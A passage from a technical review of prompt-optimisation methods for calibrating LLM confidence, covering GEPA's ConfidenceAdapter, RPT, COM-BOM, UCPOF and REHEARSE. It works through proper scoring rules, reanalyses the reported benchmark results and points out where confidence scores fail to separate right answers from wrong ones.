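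Scoring each prompt by its improvement over its own constant forecast can still reward wrong answers. Suppose prompt A made the model give deliberately wrong answers to 30 of its 100 questions, with 0% confidence, and answer the rest as before. Accuracy would fall from 70% to 49%, but the improvement over the constant forecast would rise from zero to 41%. *Forecasting* also lists this kind of relative score as improper. It is useful for reporting results alongside accuracy, but a poor target for a search.

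### GEPA's ConfidenceAdapter

ConfidenceAdapter (March 2026) is an add-on for GEPA, the prompt optimiser that revises prompts after written reflection on errors. It includes confidence in the score, but the score is still not proper. It works on classification, where the target model must pick a label from a fixed list, and it measures confidence by the token probability of the chosen label instead of the model's stated confidence.

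GEPA's default adapter gives 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. GEPA's *Confidence-Aware Prompt Optimization for LLM Classification* argues that this treats a lucky guess at 51% the same as a secure answer at 99%. ConfidenceAdapter's score for a label with probability $p$ is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if wrong} \\ 0.3 + 0.7 \times p/0.99 & \text{if right and } p < 0.99 \\ 1 & \text{if right and } p \ge 0.99 \end{cases}$$

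A right label scores 0.654 at a stated probability of 50% and 0.972 at 95%. A wrong label scores 0 at any probability, so stating a higher probability can raise the score but never lower it. If a label has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.43, while stating 99% gives 0.60.

Tan and colleagues give a general test that shows the problem. Write $f(p)$ for the score of a right answer and $g(p)$ for that of a wrong one. For honesty to be the best policy, a small change in confidence must bring no gain at $p = q$, so

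$$q f'(q) + (1-q) g'(q) = 0$$

Here $f'$ is positive below 0.99 and $g'$ is always zero, so the sum can't be zero. The software's two other scoring options also give every wrong label a 0, so they fail for the same reason.

ConfidenceAdapter, though, is meant to improve classification, not calibration. GEPA's guide to the software, *Confidence-Aware Classification Optimization*, warns that the token probabilities are not calibrated and advises users who need true probabilities to correct them afterwards. The score is also only part of the method. The optimiser model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tests, receives written feedback that does distinguish between errors. When a wrong label has a probability of 99% or more, the optimiser is told that the prompt is "actively misleading" the model and is asked for an explicit rule to tell the two labels apart.

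GEPA's test used GPT-4.1-mini as the target model on three datasets: AG News (four news topics), Emotion (six emotions) and Rotten Tomatoes (positive and negative film reviews). Each run had 120 optimisation examples and 40 development examples per label, and lasted about ten rounds. The test sets had 2,000, 1,390 and 1,066 examples.

| | AG News | Emotion | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, seed prompt | 83.7% | 54.0% | 91.5% |
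| Accuracy, default adapter | 85.8% | 58.4% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy, ConfidenceAdapter | 87.9% | 60.2% | 93.2% |
| Errors at 99% or more, default adapter | 69.7% | 71.5% | 78.1% |
| Errors at 99% or more, ConfidenceAdapter | 69.8% | 76.5% | 78.1% |

Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with the default adapter on AG News, 1.8 higher on Emotion and the same on Rotten Tomatoes. Much of the gain on AG News came from a rule that articles about software, hardware or technology products belong under science and technology, even when they discuss money. The model correctly labelled 81.8% of science and technology articles, up from 65.6%.

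These results come from a single run of each adapter, and the gain on Emotion amounts to 25 examples, so it could be chance. The test also changed the score and the feedback together. On AG News, about 94% of correct labels already had a probability of at least 99% with the default adapter's prompt, and would have scored exactly 1 under either method. This suggests that the richer feedback helped more than the new score did, but confirming it would require testing each change separately.

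GEPA notes that the distribution of confidence hardly changed. On Emotion, the share of errors made with at least 99% confidence rose from 71.5% to 76.5%. The number of these errors rose from about 413 to 423, while the number of less confident errors fell from about 165 to 130. The new prompt improved classification mostly by removing less confident errors, which makes the token probabilities a worse guide to which of the remaining labels are wrong.

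Making the score proper would require only a small change to the software. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, a wrong label would score −0.98 at 99% confidence and −0.26 at 51%, so the search would favour the less confident error. It is uncertain whether a rewritten prompt could make GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities less extreme.

### One combined score or a set of trade-offs

The simplest way to reward both accuracy and calibration is to combine them into one number, such as accuracy minus $\lambda$ times the Brier score, but the ranking of prompts then depends on the weight $\lambda$. Of the invented prompts above, C is 10 points more accurate than B and its Brier score is only 0.014 worse, so C beats B unless $\lambda$ is greater than about 7. That is far above the safe limit of 1. With $\lambda$ at 7, B and C both score about −0.6, and a prompt that got every answer wrong with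 0% confidence would beat them with a score of 0.

The search can instead keep several prompts. Under the definition that *MAGE* (2026) applies to prompts, one prompt *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search discards dominated prompts and keeps the rest, which form the *Pareto front*. With accuracy and the Brier score as objectives, B and C both dominate A, but neither dominates the other. The user can then decide whether 10 points of accuracy matter more than confidence that helps identify errors.

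A front can also contain prompts that no weighting would select. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, notes that this is a general limit of weighted sums. Suppose a prompt D has 74% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.195. Neither B nor C dominates it. But D beats B only if $\lambda$ is below about 4.4, and beats C only if $\lambda$ is above 12, so no value of $\lambda$ ranks D first. Someone who needs a Brier score below 0.196 and wants the highest accuracy would still choose D.

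That kind of requirement leads to a third approach, which is to set a minimum for one measure and optimise another. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) offers separate algorithms for finding the best prompt that meets such limits and for finding the whole Pareto set, both designed for a limited number of tests. A minimum accuracy also rules out prompts that score well by making the model give up on questions.

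A Pareto front is useful only if it has enough candidates. In *MAGE*, whose objectives include accuracy and prompt length, three new prompts per round differed too little in accuracy for a meaningful comparison, but five were enough. The front also needs sound objectives. If ECE replaces the Brier score in the example, A dominates B, so the search discards B, the only prompt whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ConfidenceAdapter can pass GEPA two objectives, accuracy and the probability of the chosen label, but the second is highest when the model is certain of every label it chooses, including the wrong ones.

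## Rewriting the instructions from diagnosed errors

A score can rank two prompts, but it gives an optimiser model little information about what to change. Some methods therefore add a written diagnosis of the errors. Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT), which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published in May 2026, uses confidence both to diagnose errors and to choose the final prompt. In their experiments, both accuracy and the Brier score improved, but much of the Brier improvement came from the higher accuracy.

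### How RPT works

Each round of RPT has five steps, and a final selection follows the last round.

1. The optimiser model calls a function that runs the current prompt on the whole optimisation set. For every question, the function collects the target model's answer, reasoning and stated confidence.
2. A critic model looks at each wrong answer alongside the question, the correct answer, the target model's reasoning and its confidence. It returns one to three *failure modes*. Each has a label of two to six words, a definition, an explanation of this particular error and the evidence for it.
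3. A clustering program based on GPT-4.1 groups similar failure modes.
4. The function returns a report that describes the largest groups and gives averages for the whole set, including accuracy, mean confidence and the Brier score.
5. The optimiser model reads this report along with those from earlier rounds. It then revises the prompt, or stops if progress has levelled off.
6. The program chooses among all the prompts by their results on the development set, using a score that includes calibration.

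The labels have to be general enough to group similar errors. For HotPotQA, the critic's instructions rule out names and dates in labels and give "wrong bridge entity" as a good label. The bridge entity is the person, place or thing that links one passage to the next. If the question asks where a film's director was born, the bridge entity is the director.

The program reports a group of failure modes to the optimiser model only if it contains more than 10% of the total. If the seed prompt gets about 55% of the 300 HotPotQA questions right, the critic has about 135 wrong answers and produces between 135 and 400 failure modes. A pattern must then appear at least 14 to 41 times to be reported. This threshold keeps one-off errors from turning into rules. It can also hide problems that are individually rare but common in total, especially on Formula, a set of financial calculations, where the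 program makes 20 groups instead of the usual 10 and at most nine can pass.

The optimiser model is also instructed to turn each failure into a concrete check, avoid general advice and keep the output format unchanged. It should prefer revising, merging or deleting existing rules to adding new ones. The earlier reports are meant to help it notice declining scores and avoid repeating edits that did not work.

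### Only wrong answers get a critique

The critic receives the target model's confidence, but its task is to explain why the answer was wrong, not why the confidence was too high. It receives only questions the target model got wrong, so if the target model answers correctly with 30% confidence, no critique points out that the confidence was too low. The optimiser model gets information about underconfidence only through the averages.

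A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when it is underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on each of 100 questions, half easy and half hard, and gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%. The critic would examine the 40 wrong answers, 35 of them to hard questions, but none of the 45 right answers to easy questions, where confidence should have been about 90%.

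The optimiser model's instructions favour the same kind of correction, because their secondary goal is to lower the Brier score and "reduce overconfidence". This suits a badly overconfident target model better than an underconfident one like Claude Opus 4.6. With an underconfident target, the optimiser model could infer from the averages that confidence was too low, but it would have no examples showing where to raise it.

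GEPA's ConfidenceAdapter, which uses token probabilities, gives feedback on right answers too. If the model chooses the right label with a probability below 90%, the feedback lists the closest alternatives. GEPA explains that this is meant to lead to a rule that resolves the ambiguity. But this treats any such doubt as a fault in the prompt, when some texts are themselves ambiguous and a probability of 60% may be appropriate for them.

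*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied critiques of the confidence itself. It proposed written critiques as an alternative to training on target numbers, because the correct confidence for a single answer is hard to establish and often requires sampling many answers. Critiquing the model's confidence in its specific answer suited multiple-choice questions, while critiquing the uncertainty of the question worked better for open-ended ones. The main method trains the model on the critiques, so it is not prompt optimisation, but an optimiser like RPT could use the idea by critiquing a sample of right answers too.

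### How GEPA searches

RPT's main competitor on calibration is a version of GEPA. RPT revises one prompt after analysing all of its errors, while GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and revises them using very small samples.

GEPA starts with a pool containing only the seed prompt. In each round it picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a small random batch of questions, and gives the results to the optimiser model with a score and written feedback. The feedback can include anything the scoring program produces, such as error messages from failed code. The optimiser model writes a new prompt, and GEPA runs it on the same batch. If the score improves, GEPA tests the new prompt on a separate selection set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the selection set.

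Agrawal and colleagues used batches of only three questions. They instructed the optimiser model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the target model might not have that information later. The optimiser was also told to record any general strategy that worked.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise at random from those that achieve the best score on at least one selection question, excluding any that another prompt dominates. A prompt's chance of being chosen is proportional to the number of questions on which it is best or tied for best. For example, suppose there are two prompts, A and B. A gets seven out of ten questions right, and B gets six right, including the three that A misses. GEPA picks A with probability 7/13 and B with probability 6/13. B may contain a useful rule that A lacks, and a search that always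 revised the prompt with the best average would never build on it.

This is a Pareto front across questions, whereas the fronts in the previous section were across objectives such as accuracy and the Brier score. In a test on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA's selection rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. Always revising the best prompt raised it to 54.9, and keeping a pool of the best four raised it to 54.0.

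With GPT-4.1 mini as the target model, GEPA improved scores on six tasks by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2, the current version of MIPRO. The score on LiveBench-Math rose from 58.2 to 64.1, and on HotPotQA from 38.0 to 69.0. The HotPotQA scores are not comparable with RPT's because the system also had to search for the relevant passages. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat a form of reinforcement learning by 6 percentage points on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the target model.

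Three questions can reveal a missing rule, but they give almost no information about calibration. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time will still get at least one of three answers wrong in 27% of batches, while one that states 90% but is right only 70% of the time will get all three right in 34% of batches. An optimiser model that saw one batch from each could easily mistake the calibrated model for the overconfident one. RPT's full run on 300 questions would leave little doubt about a 20-point gap. GEPA can use batches larger than three, though. In its test of ConfidenceAdapter, it drew 20 examples per label in each round, or 80 across the four news topics.

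The version of GEPA that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared with RPT differs from ConfidenceAdapter. It uses stated confidence and adds confidence and calibration information to the optimiser model's feedback, but it still selects prompts mainly by task performance. If a revision improves only the stated confidence, the task score stays the same, so the search can discard the new prompt even when the optimiser model has used the calibration feedback well.

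### Results with GPT-4.1 as the target

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the target model on three tasks:

| | Task | Optimisation set | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Combining facts from several passages | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics problems | 123 | 123 | 122 |
| Formula | Calculations with companies' financial data | 500 | 300 | 200 |

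The experiments used four optimiser models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, a Gemini Pro model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Running each model with both methods on all three tasks gave 24 optimised results.

GPT-5 was the best optimiser for RPT. On HotPotQA, it raised accuracy from 55.5% to 68.4% and lowered the Brier score from 0.438 to 0.241. The 12.9-point accuracy gain was RPT's largest on any task, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of an accuracy measured on 500 questions is about 2 points.

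The confidence-aware version of GEPA also improved accuracy and the Brier score on HotPotQA with all four optimisers. Its gains were more limited on the other two tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the optimiser, confidence feedback did not improve performance on LiveBench-Math and slightly reduced it on Formula. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that the extra information may distract a less capable optimiser. RPT improved both measures more consistently.

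On Formula, however, RPT's accuracy gains were smaller and it fell behind ACE, a method that keeps a growing written playbook of lessons from earlier attempts. Such a playbook may suit financial conventions better than a short list of common failures does. The optimiser model also responded to many different Formula errors with similar safeguards, which suggests it could not identify the rule each error required.

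Unlike GEPA, RPT uses the full optimisation set, groups the errors, keeps earlier reports and includes calibration in the final selection. Any of these differences could account for its more consistent results. The selection rule seems an especially likely reason for the better Brier scores, and this would be easy to test by applying RPT's rule to the prompts in GEPA's pool.

RPT also takes more computation per revision than GEPA. On HotPotQA, each round takes 300 runs of the target model and a critique of every wrong answer. GEPA needs only a few runs to try a new prompt, although it then uses most of its runs on the selection set. Both methods need this computation only while optimising the prompt, whereas a method like SteerConf needs extra calls for every question it answers.

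### What the optimiser model changed

For HotPotQA, the seed prompt had three instructions: reason from the passages, be concise but thorough, and check that the passages support the answer. GPT-5 wrote a prompt with ten, several of them long. Many concern the form of the answer. The target model must copy the shortest suitable phrase from the passage, give only the year if the question asks for one, and shorten "about 100" to "100". Others help it follow a chain of facts to the end or choose between people with the same name.

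Rules about the form of answers can improve both scores without helping the model find more facts. HotPotQA is sensitive to the exact form of an answer. If the model writes "about 100" with 95% confidence and the grader accepts only "100", the answer counts as a confident error and adds about 0.90 to the total squared error. If the new rule leads the model to write "100" with the same confidence, the answer would add 0.0025. It isn't clear how much of the 12.9-point gain came from such cases, but errors of form were among the most persistent on this task.

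The tenth instruction was the confidence scale mentioned earlier, a rubric with four levels:

| Evidence in the passages | Confidence to state |
|---|---|
| One unambiguous phrase answers the question, with no doubt about names or format | 0.85 |
| The passages support the answer, but there are several names or forms, possible problems with units or qualifiers, or minor ambiguity | About 0.55, and no higher |
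| Partial support, or weaker inferences across passages | About 0.35 |
| Weak or possibly contradicted support | 0.25 or less |

This is much more specific than a warning about overconfidence. It sets out what the target model should look for and which number it should give, with a maximum of 85% even for the best evidence. The three lower levels also define when to use numbers that the model would rarely produce by itself.

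The level at 0.55 depends partly on the grader. Suppose a passage contains both "Province of Turin" and "Turin", and either would satisfy a person who asked the question. Under the rubric, the model should still state about 55%, since the grader may reject the form it chooses. The rubric could therefore be well calibrated on HotPotQA, where an answer counts as right only if the grader accepts it, but underconfident in ordinary use, where a person wants to know whether the answer is true, even if the questions are identical.

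The four numbers are also partly guesswork. The optimiser model can tell from mean confidence and the Brier score that confidence is too high overall, but to check the 0.85 level it would need to know how often answers with a single clear source are right. If it had a report of accuracy at each level of confidence, it could correct its numbers in the next round and detect underconfidence, which the critiques miss.

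To find out which edits helped, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had GPT-4.1 list the differences between each prompt and the next. They sorted the differences into ten types per task and recorded how scores on the optimisation set changed after each type of edit. On HotPotQA and LiveBench-Math, edits to the confidence instructions were followed by some of the best results. On Formula, edits to rules about units, scale and format were followed by the largest gains, and confidence edits by smaller ones.

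They describe these results as associations, not effects. One revision can contain several edits, so a confidence rubric can get credit for an improvement that came from an arithmetic check added at the same time. The scores also come from questions whose errors the optimiser model had just read. A better test would remove only the rubric from the final prompt and rerun the prompt on the test set.

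### Longer prompts do not keep getting better

RPT's prompts tended to grow on all three tasks, despite the instruction to merge and delete rules. On HotPotQA, the development-set score made its largest gain early, then stayed fairly steady while the prompt kept growing, and Formula followed a similar pattern. On LiveBench-Math, the score improved overall but fluctuated considerably, and some later, longer prompts scored lower than earlier, shorter ones.

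Prompts grow under GEPA too. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which examined GEPA on scientific and mathematical reasoning, found that the final prompt was around twice as long as the first. The early prompts mostly described what the model should do, and later ones also described how. For algebra problems, the later prompts included specific techniques, warnings about the syntax of the proof checker Lean, and a procedure for handling false statements so that the model would not invent proofs of them.

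Such details can be worth the extra length if the model does not already apply them. But each addition responds to errors on the optimisation set, usually the most common ones first. Later rules cover rarer cases, repeat earlier rules or overfit the set's questions. Some failures, such as arithmetic errors on LiveBench-Math and choosing the wrong financial formula on Formula, persisted through many revisions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that some of these may need better tools or a different model, so more instructions could lengthen the prompt without solving the problem.

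### Comparing the results with a constant forecast

RPT lowers the Brier score on HotPotQA from 0.438 to 0.241, but a constant forecast would do better. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the accuracy $a$ yields a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which at 68.4% accuracy is 0.684 × 0.316 = 0.216.

In the following table, the first two rows are the results that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report. The other rows are separate arithmetic from their accuracy figures, and show the Brier score that the same answers would get with the same confidence every time:

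| HotPotQA, GPT-5 as optimiser | Seed prompt | RPT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.5% | 68.4% |
| Brier score with the model's stated confidence | 0.438 | 0.241 |
| Brier score with a constant forecast | 0.247 | 0.216 |
| Brier score with 100% every time | 0.445 | 0.316 |
| Brier score with 85% every time | 0.334 | 0.244 |

With the seed prompt, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored barely better than stating 100% every time would have. A model that always states 100% has a Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers, so the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered that score from 0.445 to 0.316. This fall of 0.129 is about two thirds of the 0.197 that RPT achieved.

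The remaining third reflects a change in stated confidence. But RPT's 0.241 is only slightly better than the 0.244 for a model that states 0.85, the top level of the rubric, after every answer. The gap of 0.003 is probably too small to distinguish from chance on 500 questions.

Calibration accounts for more of the improvement when each prompt's Brier score is compared with that of its constant forecast. The seed prompt's score was 0.191 worse than its constant forecast's, and the RPT prompt's was 0.025 worse. The constant forecast's score improved by 0.031. By this measure, about five sixths of the improvement came from a better match between confidence and accuracy.

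Both calculations are correct, but they differ because higher accuracy alone makes an overconfident model better calibrated. A model that always states 100% is 44.5 points too confident at the seed prompt's accuracy and 31.6 points too confident at the RPT prompt's. This is a real improvement in calibration, but an optimiser that ignored confidence could have produced it. The comparison with always stating 100% is therefore more useful for judging whether the confidence feedback worked.

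Only two of the 24 optimised results have a better Brier score than a constant forecast at the same accuracy. Both are for RPT with GPT-5 as the optimiser, on LiveBench-Math and Formula. The other 22 include all the GEPA results and all the RPT results with the three other optimisers. For these, a user who needed a probability for each answer would have got a better Brier score by using the model's average accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

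The constant forecast uses the accuracy on the test set, which a user wouldn't know in advance but could estimate from the development set. With 300 questions and 68.4% accuracy, the estimation error would worsen the expected Brier score by only about 0.216/300, or 0.0007. The method already uses the development set, so the baseline needs no extra labelled questions.

A more serious objection is that stated confidence can have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast and still be useful, because a constant forecast cannot rank answers. Suppose a model states 95% on 370 of 500 questions and gets 274 of them right, then states 55% on the other 130 and gets 68 right. Its accuracy is 68.4% and its Brier score is 0.240, close to the RPT result, but its AUROC is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a constant forecast. If the user replaced 95% with 74% and 55% with 52%, the actual accuracy at each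 level, the Brier score would fall to 0.207, which is better than the constant forecast's.

RPT's confidence on HotPotQA may be like this, or it may hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. The results table reports no AUROC, and the Brier score alone can't distinguish these cases. The two results that beat the constant forecast are more informative because, with right-or-wrong scoring, a Brier score below $a(1-a)$ is possible only if confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

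That condition may not hold for LiveBench-Math, because partly correct answers to some of its questions can score between 0 and 1. *LiveBench* (2024) describes proof questions in which the model has to put missing formulas back in the right places. The score depends on how far the model's ordering is from the correct one.

Partial credit can change the baseline in either direction. Suppose half the answers get full marks and half get 0.5, so the average score is 0.75 and $a(1-a)$ gives 0.1875. If the program compares confidence with the partial scores, a constant forecast of 0.75 is always off by 0.25, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0625. If the program counts only full marks as right, accuracy is 50% and a constant forecast of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25. The result on LiveBench-Math is therefore less certain than the one on Formula, and with 122 and 200 test questions, a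 narrow win on either could be chance.

RPT's accuracy gain on HotPotQA is solid, and GPT-5 got GPT-4.1 to stop stating close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The evidence that the new confidence scores help identify wrong answers is much weaker.

### Training a model to rewrite prompts

RPT and GEPA each use a fixed optimiser model to produce a single prompt for all questions. The model that rewrites the prompt can also be trained. Chien and Huang (2025), in *CAPR*, trained a *prompt refiner* that modifies the user's own prompt before the target model receives it. They designed it for answers written in whole sentences, for which confidence is harder to assess than for a short phrase. The refiner also draws on external knowledge. Because only the refiner is trained, the target model can be a commercial service that provides only text.

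The training rewards the refiner for the confidence and accuracy of the answers its prompts produce. Chien and Huang report that the refined prompts led to reliable answers with calibrated confidence. Unlike a fixed rubric, a refiner can adapt to each question, for instance by asking for a source when the question is about an obscure fact. But if the reward doesn't penalise confident errors enough, the refiner can learn to write prompts that make the target model sound certain. A refiner that can change the user's request could also raise accuracy and confidence by making the question easier, so anyone testing this approach would need to check the answers against the original question.

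## Putting exemplars and past scores into the prompt

RPT and GEPA rewrite the instructions, while other methods keep the instructions fixed and add evidence to the prompt. The evidence can be *exemplars*, which are solved questions that demonstrate the task, or a record of the target model's past answers, the confidence it stated for each, and whether each was right. Only the record contains information about how overconfident the model has been.

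### Exemplars do not reliably improve calibration

Exemplars usually raise accuracy, but their effect on calibration is mixed. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) gave models between zero and eight exemplars and found that, when there were only a few, accuracy and calibration error mostly rose together, with the largest jump between zero and one. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding more exemplars lowered ECE but not a stricter measure, which averages the error separately over right and wrong answers. It suggests that exemplars make the model more consistent on questions it can answer, but may also raise its confidence on questions it cannot.

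*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a plain request for stated confidence with one that included three exemplars. On TriviaQA, the exemplars worsened the Brier scores of all three models, most of all for Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 0.246 to 0.272. On GSM8K, they improved all three scores, but by only 0.001 to 0.003.

An exemplar for stated confidence also has to include a number, and it isn't obvious which one, because a single solved question has an outcome but no observable probability. The model may also copy the number. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024), a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters did this so often that few of its replies were left after the study removed those with copied numbers.

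### COM-BOM searches for a good set

Exemplars can help or hurt, and *COM-BOM* (Luo and Deshwal, 2025) searches for a set that improves both accuracy and calibration. The search starts with a pool of 32 solved questions and represents each possible prompt as a list of 32 zeros and ones, where 1 means that the exemplar is in the prompt. That gives $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible prompts.

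COM-BOM measures confidence by agreement among samples. The target model answers each question 16 times, and the most common answer counts as its answer. The confidence is the share of the 16 that match it, so if 12 of them choose option C, the answer is C with 75% confidence. The results therefore don't show whether the same exemplars would improve a confidence score that the model writes itself.

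The search works as follows:

1. It tests 20 random subsets of the pool on a validation set (the development set in the terms used here) and measures accuracy and ECE.
2. It fits two *surrogate models* to these results, one for accuracy and one for ECE. Each predicts the result of any untested subset and gives a margin of uncertainty, without running the target model.
3. It picks the subset that the surrogates expect to add most to the current set of best trade-offs.
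4. It tests that subset, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2, until it has used its budget of 200.

The surrogates are Gaussian processes, which predict that similar inputs have similar results. Luo and Deshwal define the similarity of two subsets $z$ and $z'$ as

$$k(z, z') = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{32} \frac{1}{\ell_j}\,\mathbf{1}[z_j \neq z'_j]\Bigr)$$

Identical subsets have a similarity of 1. Each exemplar that is in only one of the two subsets multiplies the similarity by $\exp(-1/\ell_j)$, which is 0.90 if $\ell_j$ is 10 and 0.37 if it is 1. The program fits a separate $\ell_j$ for each exemplar, so some exemplars can affect the similarity much more than others.

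In step 3, COM-BOM values a whole set of trade-offs by its *hypervolume*, which is an area when there are two objectives. Each subset is a point with accuracy on one axis and 1 minus ECE on the other, and it covers the rectangle between that point and the origin. A subset with 50% accuracy and an ECE of 0.30 covers 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.350. One with 48% accuracy and an ECE of 0.25 covers 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.360. The rectangles mostly overlap, so together they cover 0.374. A candidate that is worse on both objectives than an existing subset adds no area.

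The surrogates predict a distribution of results for each candidate subset, so the program averages the added area over that distribution. A subset can score well because its predicted result is good or because the prediction is very uncertain. To keep the calculation manageable, the program searches only near one of the best subsets found so far, adding or removing a few exemplars at a time.

### What the search gained

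Luo and Deshwal tested COM-BOM on 13 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The averages they report appear to be too low. They match the results for the individual subjects only if one divides by a number of questions that includes a 14th category missing from the table. The corrected columns below leave that category out of the count:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, reported | ECE, reported | Accuracy, corrected | ECE, corrected |
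|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 43.5% | 0.317 | 47.1% | 0.344 |
| The 10 most similar to each question | 43.6% | 0.291 | 47.3% | 0.315 |
| All 32 exemplars | 44.6% | 0.281 | 48.3% | 0.304 |
| COM-BOM | 45.3% | 0.252 | 49.1% | 0.273 |

The correction doesn't change the ranking. Including all 32 exemplars without any search accounted for more than half of the fall in ECE. The search lowered ECE by a further 0.03 and raised accuracy by less than a point. Its advantage was larger in subjects where some exemplars seem to do harm. In law, using all 32 raised ECE from 0.398 to 0.456, while COM-BOM's selection lowered it to 0.376. In biology, COM-BOM's results were almost identical to those with all 32.

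With errors this large, the models were probably overconfident at nearly every level. If so, ECE is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, and a change in ECE can be split into changes in each. Qwen3-8B's average confidence would have fallen from about 81.5% to 76.4% while its accuracy rose by 2 points, so most of its improvement came from lower confidence. Luo and Deshwal also tested Llama 3.3 70B, whose corrected accuracy rose from 49.9% to 55.4% while ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.274. By the same arithmetic, its average confidence would have risen slightly, from 81.0% to 82.8%, so all of its improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy.

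An ECE of 0.27 is still very poor. COM-BOM also optimises ECE, which can favour confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and Luo and Deshwal report neither a Brier score nor AUROC. ECE would be easy to replace with the Brier score, since the search works with any two measures.

The search requires many answers even though it tests few subsets. For mathematics, 200 tests on 659 validation questions with 16 answers each come to about 2.1 million answers. These answers are short because the prompt asks only for the letter of an option, and all the Qwen3-8B experiments together took about 126 GPU hours. Generating the same number of answers with a model that reasons at length would take much more compute.

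### Choosing exemplars by first-token uncertainty

A cheaper approach is to score each exemplar separately instead of testing whole sets. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, do this in UCPOF, a method for classification tasks. It relies on the probabilities of the first token of the model's reply, which usually settles the label. The uncertainty score for a question is

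$$u = \log_{10}\bigl(H \times (1-\pi_y)^2 + 10^{-8}\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the 50 most likely first tokens, which measures how widely the probability is spread among them. $\pi_y$ is the share of the labelled data with the predicted label $y$. The tiny constant only avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

UCPOF runs the model on the labelled data with a few random exemplars in the prompt. The new exemplars are the correctly answered questions with the lowest uncertainty, typically four to eight of them. UCPOF makes this selection only once, so it is not an iterative search.

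Chen and colleagues include $\pi_y$ partly to stop common labels from crowding out rare ones among the exemplars, but the formula seems to do the opposite. If $H$ is 0.5, a label that makes up 60% of the data scores −1.10, and one that makes up 5% scores −0.35. The procedure selects the lowest scores, so it favours the common label, and it doesn't require an exemplar for every label.

The selected exemplars alone made little difference. Using them instead of random ones raised average accuracy over six datasets from 72.1% to 73.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.8% to 64.7% for Llama 3 8B, but lowered it by 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. About half of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from three more correct answers on CB, a dataset about whether one text supports another, whose test set appears to have only 56 questions.

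The rest of UCPOF changes the prompt for individual questions. If the first answer's uncertainty is above a threshold, the program retrieves similar labelled examples, adds them to the prompt and runs the model again. It sets the threshold so that at least 90% of the wrong answers on the labelled data have uncertainty above it. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy to 78.1%, compared with 72.3% when the program retrieved examples for every question.

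That lead also comes almost entirely from CB, where constant retrieval got only 48.2% right, against 82.1% for UCPOF. On the other five datasets, the two averages differ by 0.1 points. For Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues report an average of 73.8% for constant retrieval, but their results for the six datasets average 77.2%, above UCPOF's 76.0%. UCPOF's clearer benefit is that it needs less retrieval. With Qwen2.5-7B, it retrieved examples for only about half of the questions.

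UCPOF uses uncertainty to improve accuracy, and there is little evidence that it improves calibration. In the only ECE comparison, adding $\pi_y$ to the method reduced ECE from 0.194 to 0.180, again mostly because of CB. Chen and colleagues do not test whether selected exemplars give better calibration than random ones.

### Showing the model its own record

A prompt in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) shows a judging model past questions similar to the current one, with the answering model's responses and whether each was correct. It then asks for the probability that the current response is right. Neither COM-BOM nor UCPOF gives the target model any information about its own reliability.

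*Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025) has the target model build up its own record. The idea comes from a game for people, developed in 2012 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Players answer two-option questions, state a confidence between 50% and 99%, and gain or lose points. Critch, one of the game's designers, explains in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* that the score is meant to make stating one's honest confidence the best strategy.

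Fang and colleagues revised their method in 2026 and named it REHEARSE. It has two stages:

1. The target model plays 50 rounds on four-option questions from TruthfulQA. In each round it gives an answer and a confidence, and then receives the correct answer, its points and its running totals.
2. The program puts the record of all 50 rounds before each new question. It tells the model to study the feedback and adjust its confidence if it was too high or too low, then to reason step by step, answer and state its confidence.

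The points come from a log score. For a question with four options and stated confidence $c$, they are

$$\text{points} = \begin{cases} 30\log_2(4c) & \text{if right} \\ 30\log_2\bigl(\tfrac{4}{3}(1-c)\bigr) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under this proper scoring rule, a model that reports 25% confidence, the same as a random guess, gets 0 points whether it is right or wrong. At 90% it gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong, and at 99% it gains 60 or loses 187.

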